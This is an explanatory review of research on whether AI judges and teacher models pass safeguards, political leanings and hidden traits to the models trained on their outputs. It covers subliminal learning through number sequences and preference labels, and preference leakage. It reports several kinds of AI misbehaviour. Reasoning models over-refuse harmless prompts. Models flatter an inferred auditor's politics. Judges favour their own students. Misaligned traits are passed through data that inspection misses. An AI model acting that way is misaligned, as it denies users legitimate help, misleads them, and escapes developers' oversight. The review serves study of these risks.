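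*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) suggests why skills may transfer more easily than safeguards. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' text picked up benchmark skills but little of the triggered refusal. Students trained on the teachers' word probabilities could pick up much more of the refusal. Real safeguards are also conditional, since they apply only to rare requests, but a dangerous request is easier to recognise than an arbitrary trigger.

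Other results count against Anthropic's claim. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a DeepSeek model gained 25.3% on safety after training on data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, though its reasoning got somewhat worse. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher model until it refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but its student learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming overcautious.

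Safeguards can also become distorted when they carry over. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested models that had learned from a teacher model that reasons at length. These models leaked private information less often than ordinary chat models but refused 32% of harmless moral prompts, compared with 0.52% for the ordinary models.

These results support a weaker version of Anthropic's claim, that safeguards don't automatically carry over with skills. Whether they do depends on which answers the developer collects and how it trains on them. Safeguards have even less chance to carry over when the developer uses a rival's model only as a grader. A developer that asks Claude to score code gets no verdicts on requests for bioweapons, so its own model learns nothing directly from that grading about refusing them.

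### Borrowers can choose what to take

A developer can also use a rival's model to teach refusals that the rival never chose. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for censorship-safe answers on subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek chose what its models should avoid and used Claude to write the training examples.

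These requests were for text, but a rubric gives a developer similar control over verdicts. The developer could use one to make a rival judge reward evasive answers about dissidents and penalise evasive answers about medicine. The judge's own leanings would then matter mainly where the rubric was vague or the judge refused to apply it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the censorship-safe answers worked.

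CTGT, an interpretability company, tested whether censorship passes to a student model when nobody asks for it. It distilled a DeepSeek model into OpenAI's gpt-oss and published the result as *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one about something else, and had models from four American labs judge the answers.

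The test covered only one teacher and one student, and it left out general safety refusals. CTGT has a commercial interest in the result, because it works with regulated industries that are nervous about Chinese models. Its method corrected particular mistakes in the student's reasoning, so the training may have contained little about politics. The company plans to repeat the test with a Qwen student, which may already avoid some of the same topics.

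## Do moral and political leanings carry over?

CTGT's censorship test was about what one model learns from another's answers. Moral and political leanings could also reach a model through whatever scores its answers, such as a reward model built on a rival's weights or a rival's finished model prompted to judge. Researchers have found leanings in both, but have done much less to test whether those leanings reach a chatbot.

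### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues ran the most thorough study of inherited weights. They tested ten reward models from five developers. All ten ranked in the top 40 on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The researchers used 27 wordings of a question about the greatest thing ever and 27 about the worst thing ever, supplied one-word answers, and recorded the scores each model gave. Most of the words came from lists that psychologists use to study values. One list sorts words into agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends", "family").

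For the "greatest" questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions, so the models were not simply giving certain words high scores regardless of the question.

The effect sizes, measured as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the favoured group would be better than one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a lot. The Llama-based models also gave communion words high scores. On average, 3.7 of their ten top-scoring answers were communion words and 2.3 were agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

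A second word list covered five moral themes. On the "greatest" questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results are less solid than the agency and communion result, because only the care ranking clearly reversed on the "worst" questions. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a tendency to pick those words than a moral view.

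### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The researchers then looked for the same split in the underlying models by measuring how likely small versions of Llama and Gemma were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. The split appeared in both the chat and pretrained versions, so it existed before either company had turned its model into an assistant.

Another test ran the reinforcement learning formula backwards, starting with two models and working out the reward that would turn one into the other:

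reward = b × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant

With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, the logarithm of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's shows what a reward model would have to favour to make Gemma answer like Llama. But the raw values are misleading because junk words that both models are very unlikely to produce can score higher than real answers. If Llama gives a junk word a one-in-a-million chance and Gemma gives it one in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9. For a real answer that Llama gives 50% of the time and Gemma 5%, it is 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the real answer a score of 0.63 and the junk word a score close to zero.

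Among 85,517 possible answers, "Freedom" got the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the team compared. The gap mostly grew with model size, so a bigger model from the same family is unlikely to solve the problem. These results don't show what in the two companies' pretraining caused the split.

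### How much preference data does it take to remove?

Christian and colleagues tested whether a developer's own preference data would overwrite what a model inherits from its base model. They ran matched training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

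They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that the gap shrank appreciably only at roughly 100,000. Some developers use fewer. Hugging Face, for example, made one pair per prompt from UltraFeedback for Zephyr, which gives about 64,000.

Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough. The study includes a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and the gap between them was still striking. This is only one pair of models, though, and that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too. The result for Qwen is more worrying because so many developers now rely on it. A Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs.

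The study relied on one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, which users rarely request, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers a few words long. The reward models the researchers trained were small. Most importantly, they didn't train an assistant on any of these rewards. A preference for agency could plausibly matter when a user asks whether to leave a secure job or move away from family, since two equally good answers may stress different things.

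A model's weights can also encode political content. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) in Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model that the researchers link to alignment with the Chinese government. They tested its effect on answers to 30 questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. A reward model built on Qwen3 would start with that feature, but it is unknown whether the feature would survive preference training or affect any scores.

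### Politics in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three public reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues had trained partly on GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, was the largest and most slanted of the three models. The comparison can't show that UltraRM got its slant from GPT-4, because the models also differed in size, base model and other training data.

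The team's next experiment gives less reason to attribute the left-leaning slant to GPT-4. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using facts about science, common sense and well-known people and places, after removing anything explicitly political. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the slant was usually stronger in larger models.

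Greater accuracy in the left-leaning statements might explain the slant on climate change, but the truth-trained models showed their strongest slant on labour unions, where the dispute is mostly about values. On taxes, the right-leaning statements scored higher. A simple model that used only short word sequences didn't reproduce the pattern on three of the four datasets, so surface style probably isn't the main cause either. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive.

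Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause. Christian and colleagues suggest it is pretraining, which fits their own results, but they measured agency and communion rather than party politics.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys instead and got rather different results. It converted seven reward models' scores for the possible answers to 493 survey questions into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well. The seven models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst match was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

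These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple leftward slant. The method may partly explain them. If a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, converting those scores to percentages produces nearly equal percentages, and the model will look like a group whose members disagree with one another. A head-to-head choice between two partisan statements avoids this problem and is closer to what happens in training, which depends mostly on how the answers are ranked.

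### Prompting a rival's model to judge

A prompted judge keeps its maker's post-training, and the developer can influence it only through instructions, whereas these reward models have been retrained on the developer's own preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both types of scorer on the same material. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to user questions, each answer reflecting one side of an item from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in a person's life. The scorers were four prompted models (from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba) and two reward models that Skywork had built on Llama and Qwen.

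When given no information about the user, all six scorers leaned secular, favouring answers that gave God little importance, showed little national pride and placed less weight on respect for authority. They disagreed more about abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. The researchers sort survey respondents into four groups by their values. The group closest to the scorers' overall leaning makes up 29% of respondents, and the group with the opposite values makes up 41%.

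Swapping an American judge for a Chinese one, or a prompted judge for a reward model, might therefore change little on religion and authority, but it could matter more on abortion. One caveat is that GPT-4o may have written the secular answers better.

Judges may differ more in how they weigh an answer's qualities than in how they rate them. In the *JudgeProfile* experiments, even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality, such as detail or clarity. The weights that best explained their overall choices varied much more. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, which recalls the communion words, but the newer Gemma 4 31B stood out for giving instruction-following more weight than correctness. A developer that updates its judge may unintentionally change which qualities the judge favours.

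### Judging American politics

*Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (2023) reports that a language model scoring speakers in US political debates rated Democrats higher on average than Republicans. The researchers warned against attributing the whole gap to partisanship, because the speakers differed in other ways that could affect their scores.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges chosen for their different politics. In early tests, Grok 4.1 gave the most right-leaning answers of the models tried, GPT-4.1 mini gave the most left-leaning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle. The judges rated how strongly other models' role-play answers expressed values such as tradition and egalitarianism, and a formula turned the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.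 A judge's own politics evidently had little effect on how it labelled other models' politics.

But judges can agree and still be wrong. Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score three control answers. The left-leaning one averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, and scores varied little between judges. Either all three judges misplaced the centre or the balanced answer leaned slightly left, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

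If the judges were wrong, a developer that rewarded answers for scoring close to zero would push its model to the right of true balance, even if the judges' own answers leaned left. A judge's opinions therefore aren't enough to predict which way its verdicts would move a model, because the instructions also matter.

A model's measured political leaning can also depend on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the usual lean to the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, the lean largely disappeared. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A judge with this tendency might favour answers that defend the status quo, and a left–right test would miss that bias.

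A model's political answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduces the leftward lean in six models on three standard tests, but attributes part of it to the models assuming that a researcher is asking and giving the answers that researcher would like. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics in passing before asking a question. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user's view, and Google's Gemma declined to take a side with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives; Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too, but Grok 4.3 no longer did. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else.

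These results come from answers to questions, and a model may judge differently from how it answers. If GPT's habit extends to judging, a model trained on its verdicts might learn to agree with whoever is asking rather than adopt a particular party's positions.

### Chinese and American judges

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's reasoning model, Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100%. When the models were told nothing about the author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Companies from three countries had apparently built models with much the same opinions. National differences are easiest to see on subjects that China censors.

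Taiwan's sovereignty was the main exception. DeepSeek's average agreement was 92% with its own statements about Taiwan, 83% with o3-mini's and 56% with Grok's. If DeepSeek's ratings had served as rewards, its own position on Taiwan would have received a much higher reward than Grok's, while the two models would have received nearly the same rewards on most other subjects.

DeepSeek was less rigid as a judge than as a chatbot. In examples from *R1dacted* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 model answered a question about Taiwan's independence movement with the Chinese government's position and refused to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square. When DeepSeek's model rated two pro-independence statements by Grok without knowing who wrote them, it gave them 50% and acknowledged that Taiwan runs its own affairs.

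When Germani and Spitale attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek, by 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. DeepSeek rated one pro-independence statement at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. Answers in training data rarely come with a named author, so the blind ratings are a better guide to what a trained model would learn. A prompt that reveals the user's nationality might have a similar effect, but Germani and Spitale didn't test that.

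In other studies, American and Chinese judges gave nearly identical verdicts on political material. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini and a Chinese judge labelled the stance of 1,505 answers about US–China tensions and agreed on 97.9% of them. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 reached the same main conclusions about other models' biases, and hiding the countries' names made little difference. But the judges in both studies had to detect slant, not decide which answers deserved a high score.

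AI models' judgments of taste seem to depend little on the developer's country. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three American and three Chinese models rate 626 images of food, fashion and buildings, and compared their ratings with those of five American and five Chinese people. The two groups of people often disagreed. For instance, convenience-store food suggests low quality in the United States and fresh, reliable meals in China.

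On Chinese images, American-made and Chinese-made judges both gave scores closer to the Chinese raters' than to the American raters'. Their scores differed from the Chinese raters' by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale, and from the Americans' by 1.83. Much of this lean came from the judges rarely scoring an image below 3, while the Americans gave many of them a 1 or a 2. The lean was only about 0.1 points smaller in American-made judges than in Chinese-made ones. In most models, telling the judge to answer as an American reduced the lean but didn't remove it. Showing judges sample ratings from American raters didn't fix it either.

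*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that prompted judges and reward models both gave identical content higher scores in Hindi or Hebrew than in French, Italian or Spanish. This doesn't affect the comparison in an ordinary preference pair, because both answers are in the same language. But a developer who filters a multilingual dataset by keeping everything above a fixed score would discard too much of the French.

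No one has tested whether a Chinese AI judge's position on Taiwan would carry over to a model trained on its grades. The evidence conflicts even for models trained directly on another model's answers. CTGT found no transfer of censorship from DeepSeek to gpt-oss, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it.

### Training on political verdicts

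No published study appears to have trained copies of one chatbot on moral or political verdicts from different companies' models and then compared the copies. Two experiments from 2026 come close, using opposite approaches.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) shows that political preferences in the labels can change a model. The researchers trained copies of the same base model on feedback that came mostly from Democrats or mostly from Republicans. On 160 survey questions not used in training, the copies moved apart in the expected direction in all three model families tested. Stronger training moved them further apart. But the contrast in the feedback was deliberately extreme, and no AI judge's own politics were involved. Feedback from two judges that agree on most questions would differ much less.

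In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the political verdicts of a rival lab's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wanted Qwen to treat the two sides of American politics alike, for example by criticising Islam and Christianity equally frankly when asked. Gemini first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example for each topic. It then scored each of Qwen's answers from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and a 3 earned the most reward. They multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness, so that Qwen couldn't earn a high reward by dodging the question.

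Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen's score for even-handed language from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helping both sides from 51.6% to 95.1%, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Gemini scored 40.5% and 72.8% on the same tests. Qwen had therefore learned the standard that Gemini was told to apply, and met it better than Gemini did.

Training changed Qwen's choices as well as the wording of its answers. Its choices between US policy proposals became more centrist. In a test of trade-offs between lives, the original Qwen valued people of other races well below white people, while the trained model valued them much more equally. A judge's verdicts on one subject can evidently change a model's moral choices on another.

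This is good evidence that political verdicts can reshape a model, but weaker evidence that a judge's own politics carry over, because the instructions called for balance. Phan and colleagues point out that those politics could still carry over through Gemini's two examples, which define the middle. Suppose the left-leaning example sat at −4 and the right-leaning one at 8 on a neutral scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The midpoint would be 2, so Qwen would earn its highest reward for leaning slightly to the right. The team audited examples from several leading models before choosing Gemini's, but hasn't yet tried examples written and labelled by people.

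## Can a judge pass on traits that nobody can see in its verdicts?

A developer who reads enough of a judge's verdicts can notice that it rewards long answers, refusals or one side of a political question. Other traits may be much harder to spot. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. If verdicts can carry traits in the same way, checking a rival judge's verdicts for obvious bias won't catch all of them.

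### How number sequences can carry a love of owls

In the best-known version of the experiment, researchers tell a teacher model "You love owls" and then give it a dull task, such as extending the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 by ten values. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the remaining replies without showing it the instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal and even mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

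*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A love of owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same team also transferred misaligned behaviour by training a student on a misaligned model's written reasoning. Language models that inspected the number sequences couldn't tell which animal the teacher loved.

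Later work by Kim and Choi partly explains what the numbers contain. When they instructed a model to love a particular animal, it rated either larger or smaller numbers as more likely, depending on the animal. With made-up words, it favoured the letters in the animal's name. Thousands of sequences can share the same slight bias, even though a reader could learn almost nothing from any one of them.

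### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through numbers only if the two share a base model. They also proved that we should expect some transfer when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount, t. Let J be a table of how strongly each part of the output responds to each weight. For a given prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J t. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, that step is:

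student's step = η Jᵀ J t

Here η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by t:

t · (student's step) = η |J t|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Training on numbers can therefore pull the student towards everything in t, including the love of owls. If the two models started with different weights, J would differ between them and the result could be negative.

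Strictly, this covers only a teacher whose weights have changed, and an instruction to love owls changes no weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, which the student then learns. The researchers extracted this direction for ten traits from each of two models. Adding it improved predictions of text from the same model more reliably than predictions of text from the other. The part of the direction that shows up in unrelated text seems to be largely specific to each model.

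### From numbers to verdicts

A judge writes nothing for the trained model to copy, but a similar calculation applies if it scores each answer by how much more likely t has made that answer. On average, the training step again moves the trained model towards t. Magistrali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested something close to this in March 2026, using an instruction instead of a change in weights:

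1. An ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of a number sequence for each prompt.
2. A second copy, the judge, calculated the probability of each continuation twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once with an instruction to love a certain animal.
3. The team labelled the continuation that gained most from the animal instruction as preferred, and the one that gained least as rejected.
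4. They trained the first model on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, or on up to 10,000 of the preferred continuations with plain fine-tuning.
5. They trained another copy with the labels reversed.

The score in the third step was:

score = log P(numbers, given the animal instruction) − log P(numbers, given the neutral instruction)

Subtracting the neutral score removes whatever makes a sequence likely in general and leaves only the effect of the instruction. The team then asked each trained model, in many wordings, to choose its favourite animal from a list of five. The table shows how much more the model trained on normal labels favoured the judge's animal than the model trained on reversed labels.

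| Judge's animal | Plain fine-tuning, round 1 | Plain fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The paper gives no unit for these figures, but they are probably percentage points of probability. If they were natural logarithms, 13.34 would mean a 600,000-fold difference. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that, after DPO, the model with normal labels favoured cats more than its counterpart did on only 82% of the questions. For lions the figure was 96%, and for pandas it was 52%, which is close to chance.

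DPO on the judge's labels raised the preference for cats by 5.47 over a control model, nearly as much as training directly on numbers written by a cat-loving teacher (6.52). The labels had a much larger effect than the teacher's numbers for lions (9.51 against 1.40) and a much smaller one for pandas (0.29 against 4.64). Magistrali and colleagues suspect the judge's initial liking for pandas was too weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* suggests another possible reason. In its experiments, preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer, and adding the corresponding direction to the model's activity didn't produce them either.

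The judge determined which two of the five sequences went into each pair, as well as which of the two was better. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five, so each choice could carry up to 4.3 bits. The researchers describe the channel as carrying one bit per pair, which counts only the label for the better answer. A judge that receives two ready-made answers can pass on less information.

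In the second round, the trained models wrote new sequences and the judge scored those. According to the paper's abstract, traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but this held only for plain fine-tuning. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals. Under plain fine-tuning, the gap for cats grew only because the model with reversed labels moved further away from cats, while the one with normal labels stayed where it was.

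### What if the judge has to state its choice?

In these runs, the team read the judge's internal probabilities instead of asking for its opinion. Companies that rent out their models often don't provide these probabilities in full. The paper's exploratory test of judges that choose between two answers came closer to ordinary judging. The team asked the judge which sequence better reflected its "inner preferences", presented each pair in both orders, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to its two possible replies.

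If the labels carried the trait, the model trained on normal labels should have favoured the animal more than the model trained on reversed labels on well over half the questions. When the judge's love of the animal came only from an instruction, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The paper interprets this as the trained model resisting the judge's bias, but 0% for cats means a consistent shift in the wrong direction. Both trained models also favoured cats more than the control did, so something about the training raised that preference with either set of labels.

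The team also tried a judge with the preference trained into its weights. With the instruction added, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. Without it, they were 0%, 58% and 70%. The standard errors were mostly 5 to 7 percentage points, so only the 84% and the 70% are clearly above chance. This is weak evidence that written verdicts may carry some hidden traits. The team left tests with different model architectures to future work.

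### A larger test, with judges from other families

Kim and Choi tested many more combinations in October 2026, using reinforcement learning. A small Llama or Qwen model wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt, and a judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been instructed, or further trained, to love one animal. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the writing model under a judge made to love a different animal.

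After 80 training steps, the judge's preference had measurably transferred in 18 of the 46 usable combinations. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the scores caused it. But the effects were small: a typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal the model named in its answers rarely changed.

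Judges from the other family passed on no detectable traits in any of the 46 combinations. Kim and Choi also tried larger judges in 16 combinations, half of which used a judge from the trained model's own family, and these passed on no detectable traits either. For example, a Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters had no detectable hidden effect on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, so belonging to the same family was apparently not enough for a judge to pass on traits.

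This is because the same animal preference led these judges to favour different strings. Training moves the model towards an animal only if the judge gives extra points to strings that the model itself associates with that animal. The correlation between the new judges' extra points and the original judge's was never above 0.12.

Kim and Choi also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again using copies of the trained model. The trained models wrote only meaningless strings, yet by the end of training, four of 12 combinations had moved towards the judge's trait and two had moved away from it. The largest shift in the models' choices about their own manner was about one percentage point. A hidden channel can therefore carry traits that a developer would care about, though weakly and sometimes in reverse.

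### Ordinary text crosses between families more easily

Some hidden traits pass between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues found a weak effect even with number sequences, and the effect is stronger with ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass on positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Stalin and Ronald Reagan across model families.

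Filters had removed direct references to the preference from this kind of data, but Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often identify by reading the text. The traits that pass between model families may therefore be faint rather than invisible, which makes them closer to the style preferences that judges show openly.

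The most relevant example for a developer with a rival judge involves preference data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a filter that keeps only the preference pairs where a chosen instruction most increases a model's preference for the answer already labelled better. In one test, the instruction was to answer in Spanish, and a model trained on the selected pairs did so even though the original data contained no Spanish. The method also worked when the scoring model and the trained model came from different families.

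In lecture notes of the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain this as many weak correlations adding up. If each pair pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction, then over 100 pairs the push adds up to 2 and the variation to about 10, which is enough to hide the trait. Over 25,000 pairs, the push is 500 and the variation only about 158. The theory assumes that different models represent prompts and answers in roughly similar ways, which would explain why the selected pairs also affect other models.

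*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used this filter in its flattery and misbehaviour experiments, where a model with 1 billion parameters selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000. The selected pairs affected four other models, three of them from different developers. One developer's model can therefore give another developer's model a trait by selecting data, although a judge that labels every pair for quality does not deliberately search for such pairs.

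Software can sometimes detect a trait that people can't see in the selected pairs. The same study used an automatic search for the instruction that best explained a dataset. For the animal number sequences, 18 of 20 searches produced an instruction that named the right animal. The method was less reliable for preference pairs, and it needs a model whose inner workings the developer can access.

### How fragile is the effect?

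Whether subliminal learning works depends heavily on the model and the training method. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the standard version with an instructed teacher worked in only one of four small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B. It worked in all four when they altered the teacher's internal activity directly. This method could also make a student slightly more likely to produce specific claims, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probability stayed low.

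Subliminal learning doesn't require low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues showed this in November 2026, contradicting *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which had attributed the whole phenomenon to LoRA. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights in training did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples.

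Feng and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a stronger drift penalty as a safeguard. When preference pairs were selected for a hidden trait, quadrupling the penalty in DPO increased the transfer. They suspect that a penalty favours simple changes, and a general fondness for owls may be a simpler way to fit the data than many separate adjustments. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer in each setting, so ordinary training would usually transfer less.

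Testing a trained model for the judge's exact trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours and found that training also tends to strengthen related preferences. A related preference often grew more than the teacher's own.

### When a rival's judge shares the model's ancestry

Hidden transfer depends most on the judge and the model being trained sharing the same starting weights, and competing labs normally start from different ones. But a lab can easily recreate this condition by fine-tuning a rival's downloadable base model and using the rival's finished chatbot as the judge. If the chatbot was built from that same base model, t would be everything the rival changed in post-training, including its choices about refusals and politics.

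That is an inference from the theory and the small experiments, since no lab appears to have documented this arrangement and measured the result. The two models would also have to match closely. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it grades would have different weights, much like the pairs for which Kim and Choi found no transfer. A judge that was an unmodified copy of the starting model would have no extra trait to pass on, although its existing values could still affect its verdicts, as the "Freedom" and "Love" results suggest.

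The risk of passing on a hidden trait is probably highest when the lab uses the judge's probabilities as the reward, as in on-policy distillation, and lower when the judge only names the better answer. When a developer asks Claude or GPT to compare answers from an unrelated model, the two models don't share weights, and the developer usually doesn't have full access to the judge's probabilities. No published experiment has shown a hidden trait passing through verdicts under those conditions.

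## Why can test scores hide the judge's influence?

A developer who worries that a model has inherited its judge's preferences will probably test the finished model, and the cheapest tester is another language model. If the developer uses the same rival judge for training and testing, the judge will count those preferences as quality, because it rewards the same things in the test that it rewarded in training.

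In the earlier hedging example, the judge's 0.5 bonus for hedging raised the share of hedged answers from 10% to about 45%. If hedging doesn't affect quality, the judge's average grade still rises by 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.18. If hedging makes an answer worse by 0.3, training raises the share of hedged answers only to about 20%, and average quality falls by about 0.03. The judge's average grade still rises by about 0.02, so the loss would show up only in grades from a grader without the bonus.

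Zephyr had this problem, because GPT-4 labelled its training data and then graded it on MT-Bench and a second chat benchmark, AlpacaEval. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) also reports results on four multiple-choice tests, where GPT-4's preferences couldn't affect the scoring. The model beat every other 7-billion-parameter model in the comparison. These results are better evidence that Zephyr was a good model, but they are weak evidence of how useful it was in conversation.

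### Judges favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures a closely related problem. Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a model's scores because the judge is related to whatever produced the model's training data. The main experiment trains models to imitate another model's text, so the training uses no judge's verdicts.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other companies' models. They then compared the copies of each model two at a time on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0. The models that had written the training data judged the answers.

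Here are the AlpacaEval results for two copies of Mistral, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges compared the same two students, so the students' quality can't explain why the rows differ. Li and colleagues turn the difference into a score:

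leakage = (judge's win rate for its own student − that student's average win rate) ÷ that student's average win rate, averaged over both judges

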